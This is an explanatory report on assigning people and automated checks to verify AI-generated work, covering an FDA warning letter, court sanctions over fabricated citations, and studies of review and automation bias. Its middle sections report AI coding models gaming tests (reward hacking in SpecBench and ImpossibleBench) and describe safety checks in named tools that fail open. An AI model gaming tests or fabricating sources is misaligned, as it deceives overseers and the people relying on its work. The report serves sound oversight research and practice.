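Purolea had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and test a product. The FDA wrote that the company had to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, and that failing to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c). This regulation makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the drug. If Purolea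 resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

The word "recommendations" means the check also covers advice that never becomes a document. Inspectors found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first carrying out process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process consistently gives a product of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. Someone who read the agent's procedures line by line could have found every sentence correct and still missed this. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the regulation and look for each required item in the documents.

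A stricter regulation, 21 CFR 211.186, covers master production records, although the FDA did not cite it in the letter. One person must prepare, date and sign the record, and a second must independently check, date and sign it. A manufacturer may have a model draft the text, but two people must still sign the record.

The FDA's warning letter gave Purolea 15 working days to respond but did not impose a fine. It warned that uncorrected violations could lead to seizure of the company's products or a court injunction. The FDA could also withhold export certificates and approvals of new applications that list Purolea as a manufacturer. Purolea had already stopped production.

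The letter is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat an otherwise well-run factory, because inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) calls it the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls it the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet these duties.

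### Court filings

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading and written motion. Whoever presents the document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. A citation to an invented case fails this test whether the lawyer, a trainee or a model made it up. Rule 11 requires no record beyond the signature, so lawyers need not document which cases they opened.

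In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court held that, under the state's own rules, the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. Of 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The lawyer said he had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and put the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He had not read the final version before filing it. The court held that checking with other AI tools did not satisfy his duty, and fined him $10,000. It also declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not spotted the fabrications.

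People who never used the model can be punished too. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers over false citations that one of them had obtained from ChatGPT. The other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking the citations. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, because she had concluded that fines were too weak a deterrent. She did not sanction their firm. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (June 2025) that lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI-assisted research must check it too. It told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this happens.

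The best-known count of court cases involving AI fabrications is a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which listed several hundred decisions worldwide by the end of 2025. He includes a case if a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers. The database leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that no written decision mentions. It also doesn't count all filings made with AI, so it can't be used to estimate how often lawyers' checks fail.

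### Patient records and investment advertising

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must follow the patient record rules in 42 CFR 482.24. Every entry must be complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the care. The responsible clinician must therefore authenticate any note that a model writes from a recorded consultation.

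Under the government's instructions to hospital inspectors, clinicians cannot authenticate an entry before they are able to review it, and a hospital cannot treat their silence after a set period as approval. The second rule matters for AI-drafted notes because software could easily file any draft that a doctor has left unopened for 48 hours. The regulation does not require the doctor to compare the note with the recording, so a hospital that wants the check to catch a wrong dose has to add that requirement itself. In serious cases, a hospital that fails to meet Medicare's conditions can lose its place in the programme.

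The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the US, requires a named approver for many advertisements and mass emails. Under its Rule 2210, with some exceptions, a qualified registered principal, meaning a supervisor licensed for the role, must approve any written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days before the firm uses it. The content must be fair, balanced and not misleading. The firm must keep a copy and record the dates of use, the principal's name and the date of approval. FINRA can fine, suspend or, in serious cases, expel a firm that breaks its rules.

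Whether an AI-drafted message needs approval before release can depend on the number of recipients. If a model writes one email about a fund for 500 clients, a principal must approve it first. If it answers a single client's question, the firm must supervise such correspondence but generally does not need to approve each reply in advance. A firm that replaces a newsletter with individually written emails could therefore have many more outputs and fewer checks before release. Its register should have separate rows for the two kinds of message.

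### Who has to be named, and who has to be independent

| Rule | Individual identified? | Second person required? | Record of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | No; a company can hold responsibility | No | None for each text |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes, as overseer | No | System logs, which may not show a check |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, at least two | Yes | Verifiers' identities in the logs |
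| FDA, master production records | Yes, two signers | Yes | Two dated signatures |
| US federal courts, Rule 11 | Yes, the signer | No | Signature |
| Medicare, patient records | Yes, the responsible person | No | Dated and timed authentication |
| FINRA, Rule 2210 | Yes, the principal | Not stated in the rule | Principal's name and approval date |

Most of these rules identify a person, but only Article 14(5) and the FDA's rule on master production records clearly require a second person. In many cases, the person who instructed the model may also sign for its output. There is a good reason for this with patient records, because the doctor was in the room and knows what the patient said, whereas an independent colleague could check the note only against the recording, if there is one. But anyone with access to a law library can look up court citations, so a firm could have a colleague check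 them first and still have the responsible lawyer read every case before signing.

Editorial responsibility under Article 50(4) only determines who is liable, so the publisher still has to choose who does the human review. If the register's verifier column names only the company, no individual is assigned to the review, and the company may not notice until a regulator asks who reviewed the text.

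If a rule assigns the check to a particular role, the person in that role belongs in the verifier column. Automated tests and other models can be listed as extra steps. The rule also limits who can deputise for that person. For example, only another suitably qualified principal can stand in to approve a brokerage firm's mass email, and a doctor who had no part in a patient's care cannot authenticate the notes for a colleague who is on holiday.

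## Using tests and software tools as verifiers

An automated check can serve as a verifier if it compares the output with something the producer did not supply. For example, a script can verify the amount in a broker's letter to a client by comparing it with the claims database, but not by comparing it with a summary of the client's call written by the same model that wrote the letter.

Automated checks cost little to run, which changes the break-even calculation. At an error rate of 1%, having a person check every letter cost the broker more than it saved. A script might cost one cent a letter, catch only 40% of the wrong letters and reject 5% of the correct ones. It would prevent an average loss of 80 cents a letter at a cost of about 51 cents, nearly all of it for rewriting correct letters. When a check is cheap to run, its false rejection rate can matter far more than its running cost.

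### What each kind of check can decide

| Check | Compares the output with | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or schema check | Required fields, types and permitted values | Whether the next program can read the file | Whether the values are true |
| Reconciliation | A ledger, a database or a fresh calculation | Whether the figures agree | Whether the ledger is right |
| Source lookup | A library catalogue, publisher's site or court register | Whether the cited work exists, with that author, title and date | Whether the work supports the claim |
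| Software test | Expected results for chosen inputs | Whether the program gives those results | What the program does with other inputs |
| Static analysis | Rules about known faulty patterns in code | Whether the code contains those patterns | Whether the code does its job |
| Proof checker | A formal specification | Whether the program meets the specification for every input it covers | Whether the specification is what the user wanted |

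Programs that use models often check the format of a reply but not its meaning. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems act on a model's reply. For each place, one AI agent, without seeing the code, worked out which checks the task required, and another listed the checks in the code. In 82% of the places, the program had checks both before and after the model call, but only 5.3% met every requirement. Many programs checked that they could read the reply but not, for example, that the proposed action was one of those available. Other analysts might require fewer checks, and Weng and colleagues judged only 17% of the gaps to be technically exploitable.

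A program needs a reference value to check meaning. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, built a different check for each kind of output in a set of 56 data tasks. For database queries, a program ran the model's query on a small test database and compared the resulting rows with the correct ones, ignoring row order. For statistics, it accepted numbers within 0.01 of the expected value. A Gemini model had drafted the expected answers for half of the tasks. Those answers might have contained mistakes, so Huang used scripts to recompute them from the source data where possible.

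The permitted difference matters in reconciliation too. If the broker's monthly premium report comes to €412,000 and the script allows a difference of 1%, an error of €4,000 passes. An allowance of one cent per line would catch it. Neither setting would detect a premium that someone entered wrongly in the ledger.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied changes that coding agents proposed to tidy existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of these changes into the project's main code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, which checks code quality. Developers also merged some that triggered warnings from Bandit, a security checker, without any visible discussion of security. The projects may never have run these tools themselves. But if a project does run a tool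 and developers are free to ignore its warnings, the tool cannot stop a release and so cannot be an explicit verifier.

### A research memo with 20 citations

The broker asks a model for a research memo on flood insurance. The memo has 20 citations, each with a short quotation.

In the first check, a script searches library catalogues and publishers' sites for the author, title and year of each of the 20 cited works, and finds exact matches for 18. Another is a real article cited with the wrong year, so the script rejects the citation and the drafter corrects it. The script cannot find the last work, a report, so its citation stays "not verified" until a colleague finds the report on a town council's website.

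The second check is a text match, which searches each source for the quoted words. The script has to fetch the sources itself, because a model that made up a quotation could also have made up the extract it came from. The script finds 16 quotations at the first attempt, and two more once it ignores end-of-line hyphens and differences in apostrophe style. Another quotation is from a source behind a paywall, so a colleague has to obtain the text before the script can search it. The last is the model's own paraphrase in quotation marks, and the drafter replaces it with the author's words. A text match would probably have caught the false court quotation in Deloitte's report.

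The memo can still be wrong even though every citation has passed both checks. It states that home insurance premiums rose by 12% after a flood, and quotes a source that contains the words "premiums rose by 12%", but that sentence in the source is about commercial property. Another quotation comes from a paragraph in which the author describes an opinion in order to reject it.

Whether a source supports a claim depends on the text around the quotation, so this check needs another verifier, such as a person who reads the passage or, with some loss of certainty, another model. The script can save the reader time by opening each source at the matching words. The register should list the lookup, the text match and the reading separately, each with its own verdict. If it had a single box marked "citations checked", a partner could easily assume the reading had been done when only the lookup and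 text match had. None of these checks will reveal an important source that the memo leaves out.

### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Software provides some of the best evidence on how far a passed check can differ from acceptable work. The research organisation METR (2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that grade each solution automatically. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote for 95 of the problems. For the main comparison, METR used changes that had passed the tests, and treated every change that failed them as one the maintainers would reject.

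The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. This is a share of the changes that passed, so it is not the tests' false acceptance rate.

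The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. A maintainer who rejects a working change for poor style has found a flaw the tests were not designed to catch, but a change that passes without solving the problem shows a fault in the tests.

Some features of the study disadvantaged the models. Each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

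Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, which can make the tests too strict for other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid solutions to only one problem. METR did not choose those changes at random, so the true rate of wrongly rejected solutions could be higher.

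When a model can see the tests, a pass is weaker evidence that its code works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that covered one feature at a time. Hidden tests used the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap tended to be larger for bigger programs and weaker models.

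Zhao and colleagues call the whole shortfall *reward hacking*, meaning that an agent earns its score without doing the task. Some agents did take deliberate shortcuts, but ordinary mistakes in a large program could also produce features that work alone and fail together. The shortfall is therefore a poor measure of intent and more useful for measuring how far visible tests overstate the code's quality.

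### Tests written by the producer

Suppose the broker's price list gives a discount to customers "over 65", and the coding model interprets this as including customers aged exactly 65. If the same model writes the tests, it may well include one that checks that a 65-year-old gets the discount, and the code will pass. Such tests can find places where the code departs from the model's interpretation of the task, but not errors in the interpretation itself.

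Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in five models. They had each model write programs for tasks from three standard benchmarks and kept only the faulty ones. They discarded those whose faults were too obvious and, for each task, chose the program whose fault was hardest to find. They then had the model write tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a new conversation that gave it only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

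The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone detected about 25%. All five models did better with the description alone. When the model could see the code, asking it to reason step by step or to question its own tests did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the code and questioned its tests, it wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

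*Coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was also a poor guide. It was above 90% in almost every setting, including those where the tests missed most faults. A test can run the faulty line and still expect the wrong answer. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference, though they did not measure it directly.

Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers selected difficult ones. But the same model also wrote both the code and the tests, and it can misread the same sentence both times, even in a new conversation.

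Other researchers have found that models can write tests that require faulty behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for code that contained a bug. On average, 3.84% of the tests confirmed the bug as correct behaviour, and 2.98% detected it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a program that compares two text objects of different types, which can never be equal. The model treated the faulty result as intended and wrote a test that requires it.

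*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers made small deliberate changes to existing code and counted how many the tests detected. This measures whether tests can detect changes from the code's current behaviour. If the code is already wrong, tests that match the wrong behaviour can still score well, so the result is compatible with the others. The researchers could not establish how much people had guided or rewritten the tests in one of the projects.

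Developers seem more wary of AI-written tests than of human-written ones. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents were willing to accept added tests without further explanation if a person had written them and the automated checks had passed. For AI-written tests, the figure was 61.5%. These are stated intentions, and people in a hurry may behave differently.

Running a repair's accompanying test on the old code first is a quick way to assess the test. If it passes there too, it cannot show that the repair worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up slow programs. Of 28 merged changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unrepaired code. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), the developers who review AI-written repairs strongly prefer a test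 that fails before the repair and passes after it.

### Specifications that share a mistake

A proof checker covers every input in its scope, whereas tests cover a sample. But it can prove only that a program meets its *formal specification*, a statement in logic of what the program must do. If a model writes the specification, a misunderstanding of the requirements can end up in the specification instead of the program.

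*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, five were correct. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is position 1, counting from zero, but a faulty program that returns −1 would pass a check against any of the eight. Choosing the most common specification makes things worse here, because it is wrong.

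Dai and colleagues tried to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write the specification in two formal languages. A program builds both languages for the task from fragments of the model's earlier attempts. It cuts the fragments differently for each language, so the model cannot carry the structure of one version over to the other. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic automatically, then compares the two versions. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves that they mean the same thing.

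The researchers measured the effect by calculating how often the two specifications in a pair had the same meaning when both were wrong. They used GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash on two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench.

| Tasks | Same wrong meaning, one language | Same wrong meaning, two languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% |
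| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% |

Using a second language reduced shared mistakes by 13% on HumanEval+ and by 43% on LiveCodeBench. More than a fifth of the wrong pairs on HumanEval+ still agreed, so comparing the two versions would not reveal the mistake. Their independence is limited because both come from the same model and the same fragments.

The full method also accepted a specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% when the researchers took the most common specification. Between 50% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct by the looser of two standards, depending on the model and the tasks. This share was higher than for the most common specification in every setting, but an organisation would still need people to review the accepted specifications and handle the many tasks without one.

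Disagreement between the two versions can point to a fault in the instructions. One task description left out how to treat an empty word, and the model mostly used one reading in the first language and the opposite in the second. Only the person who set the task can decide which reading is correct.

### Who writes the tests, who may change them, and what happens when a check cannot run

Someone who knows what the output is for should write the expected results, at least for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. At the broker, a member of the pricing team could take a dozen imaginary customers, including one aged exactly 65, and calculate their premiums by hand from the approved price list. A model can add further tests, preferably in a new conversation that contains the price list but not the code. *TestJack* (2026) lists typical errors that gaps in tests let through, such as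 incorrect default values, poor handling of boundary cases and a change made in only one of several similar places. The person who reviews the tests can check that they cover each of these. It also helps to hide some tests from the coding model, as Zhao and colleagues did.

The producer should not be able to change the tests that decide whether its work passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by disregarding the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to almost none, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. With read-only tests, the models recovered their ordinary performance but still found ways to pass without editing the tests.

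Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a way to stop and refer a faulty task to a person. This reduced GPT-5's rate of improper passes from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models may respond differently. The option is easy to provide, and tests do become outdated, for instance when the price list changes. The broker could give the coding model read-only access to the tests and name one person in pricing who may change them. That person should record the reason for each change and make it separately from any change to the code.

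Sometimes a check cannot run because a library catalogue is offline or a test server has crashed. The workflow should then mark the output "not verified" and hold it until the check runs or a named person does it by hand. Weng and colleagues found programs that release the output instead. Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a policy. It allows the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. STORM, a program that writes research articles, uses a model to judge whether a topic is suitable and refuses only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval.

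A check can also run correctly and have no effect. In Skyvern, a program that operates web browsers, the policy check refused an action in every trial, but the code that carries out actions never read the decision. Before relying on an automated check, the broker can disconnect it, feed it an unreadable reply and give it an output it should reject, and confirm each time that nothing goes out.

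## Appointing a person as verifier

A script can confirm that the amount in a client letter matches the claims database, but someone still has to judge whether the letter answers the client's question and whether it omits anything important. Entering a person's name in the register doesn't give them the ability to do this. Studies of doctors, security staff and programmers also show that capable people miss errors, and miss more under some conditions than others.

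### What the verifier needs

The verifier should be able to do the task without the model. M. Okafor, who checks client letters at the invented insurance broker, should be able to write one from the client file. A verifier who couldn't write the letter may notice a clumsy sentence but not a missing deadline, just as the drug maker Purolea overlooked process validation.

Okafor also needs the client file itself, not a model's summary of it, and hours set aside each week for checking. If Okafor has to fit the checks around a full caseload, they will get shorter whenever claims are busy, which is also when unusual letters are most common.

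Okafor must be able to reject a letter without asking anyone, and the mailing system must hold any letter Okafor rejects. Okafor should also have nothing to gain from accepting a letter. A bonus based on the number of letters sent would create pressure to accept them, and so can the way the broker handles corrections. At €40 an hour, the earlier figures of €4 for a check and €10 for a rewrite correspond to 6 minutes and 15 minutes. If Okafor has to rewrite every rejected letter, accepting one takes 6 minutes and rejecting one takes 21. Rejected letters should therefore go back to the claims handler who instructed the model.

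### The written assignment

A weak assignment might read:

> The claims team reviews AI-drafted letters for accuracy before sending them.

If an instruction to review AI-generated letters doesn't name a verifier, everyone on the team can reasonably assume that a colleague has done the review. If it doesn't mention the client file, a quick read for plausibility counts as a review. If it doesn't say what happens to a letter that fails, staff have to decide that themselves.

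A better one is longer:

> M. Okafor checks client letters drafted by the model before they go out. J. Lind checks them when Okafor is away or was the one who instructed the model. For each letter, Okafor checks the name, amount and deadline against the client file and looks for any request from the client that the letter fails to answer. Okafor does not check whether the decision on the claim was right. Okafor records "accepted", "rejected" or "not verified", with a reason for the last two. The mailing system sends only accepted letters, and rejected ones return to the claims handler. Only the head of compliance may overrule a rejection, and must do so in writing. Okafor has 20 hours a week for this work and checks at most 200 letters in that time. The head of claims assigns any letters beyond that to another named verifier or holds them.

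The last sentence protects the broker's other staff as well as Okafor, because without it a manager might assume that the decision in an accepted letter is also sound. The limit of 200 letters lets Okafor stop without having to admit to being tired or slow. If a law or professional rule requires a particular person to do the check, the assignment must name that person.

### How many people 1,000 letters take

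Checking 1,000 letters a week at six minutes each takes 100 hours, which is full-time work for nearly three people on a 35-hour week. Corrected letters need another check. On the earlier assumptions, the verifier rejects about 88 letters a week, 40 of them wrong and the rest correct, and rechecking them adds almost nine hours.

Few people can compare letters with files for seven hours a day and stay alert. If each verifier checks letters for 20 hours a week, as Okafor does, the broker needs five verifiers for the first round of checks alone. If it appoints only Okafor, for a full 35 hours a week, each letter gets about two minutes. If Okafor spends six minutes on each letter instead, the backlog grows by 650 letters a week.

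The broker can avoid this by deciding in advance which letters to check. The useful confidence score in the earlier example flagged 300 letters a week, which would take 30 hours to check. The broker has to make this choice deliberately, knowing how much time the checks will take, because otherwise the verifier will make it informally by skimming.

### What one company's reviewers did when output doubled

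*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this kind of shortage developed. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level.

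The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
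| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and the volume figures start from about the same date, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers became careless. They also don't show that reviewers trusted AI-written code more. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The total volume seems a more likely reason for the thinner reviews.

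The effect on quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had found few problems. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that their measures miss many defects and any code that is merely hard to maintain. Developers also undo a change only after someone notices a fault. The results are therefore less reassuring for a broker, because a client who receives a wrong letter may never realise it is wrong.

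This was one company, with no limits on its spending on AI tools. Other evidence on the amount of review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very productive contributors accounted for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) drew on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads and found that the extra volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

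He and colleagues advise companies that set output targets to also set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. The company they studied had a target only for merged pull requests, which it met.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Verifiers with plenty of time also miss errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't point it out. Okafor, for example, might accept a wrong deadline because the letter states it confidently, or fail to notice that the letter doesn't answer the client's second question.

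*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, held from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning.

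The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the advice, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

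The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests, because no group worked without the model. In the three cases where some doctors received flawed advice, they also lacked the good advice that the others received. Some of the 14-point difference may come from lacking good advice, and the trial can't separate this from harm caused by the flawed advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) recorded what 46 doctors answered before they saw a model's advice. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% without the advice to 82.6% with it. Doctors resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. Citations also raised the rate at which they adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%.

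The doctors themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been the more plausible ones. Even so, a verifier who opens a source and finds the expected words may become more confident in a wrong answer. The quotation about commercial property premiums in the broker's flood memo is an error of this kind.

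Experience helps a verifier catch AI errors, but it isn't enough on its own. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A verifier whose drafting model has written good letters for a month has seen a much longer run of correct suggestions than those radiologists did.

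*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found less harm. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without a model's help, four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those the researchers found that adopting its error had harmed the pathologist's reading. These were the model's own mistakes, whereas in the other two experiments with wrong advice, the researchers chose which cases would get it. Specialists may recognise some of a model's own mistakes more easily than ones chosen by researchers.

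### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In laboratory experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target, with no time limit. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

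Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Cancer remained rare in that workload, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed.

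Besides the number of cancers, the two settings differed in that the radiologists in the session knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The researchers could not run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

Checking identity documents is closer to checking letters, because it involves comparing two things. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed people 100 pairs of photographs, with one photograph in each pair on an ID card, and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants accepted a larger share of the fake IDs when 10% of the IDs were fake than when half were. In the first experiment, 24 of the 78 participants had at least a year's experience of screening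 IDs, and they showed the same pattern as everyone else. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when these made up a tenth of the pairs, and 25% when they made up half, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

Weatherford and colleagues attribute the effect to a shift in judgement. When nearly every ID is genuine, people learn to explain away differences such as a changed hairstyle, usually correctly. Lapses of attention matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed rare targets.

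No published study seems to have tested the effect in code review, and the effect may differ between letters and photographs. Checking whether a deadline of 3 March matches the client file leaves little room for a shift in judgement, though mind wandering could still affect the comparison. The shift should matter more when Okafor has to decide whether a vague paragraph answers the client's question.

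If the effect applies, the break-even rule needs a correction. The rule was applied with the verifier's false acceptance rate fixed at 20%, even when a better model reduced wrong letters from 5% to 1%. Suppose the rate rises to 40% because Okafor now sees so few errors. A check then prevents an average loss of €1.20 a letter instead of €1.60, and the broker has even less reason to check every letter by hand. Sending Okafor only the letters flagged by a good confidence score might also help keep his false acceptance rate down, because nearly 12% of those letters are wrong.

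The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also caused more false alarms. Weatherford and colleagues report that such bursts have failed in ID checking. In one of their earlier experiments, telling people how they had done made the problem worse.

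The kind of feedback may explain some of this. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The target cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. People missed fewer of them when the practice cases with known answers were a balanced mix of images with and without the cells, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The broker could similarly train verifiers on past letters, half of which are wrong. It could also plant known errors in the daily work, though this is mainly useful for measuring what verifiers miss.

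### Whether two people are better than one

When a serious error gets through, organisations often respond by adding a second signature. Hospitals have done this with medicines for decades, so there is more evidence about the practice there than in most fields.

In an *independent* double-check, the second nurse works out an answer from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's. In a *primed* double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" The second nurse then has an answer to agree with, much like a person reviewing a model's draft.

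In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5% of these, an independent check on 1% (36 doses), and an incomplete check or none on the rest.

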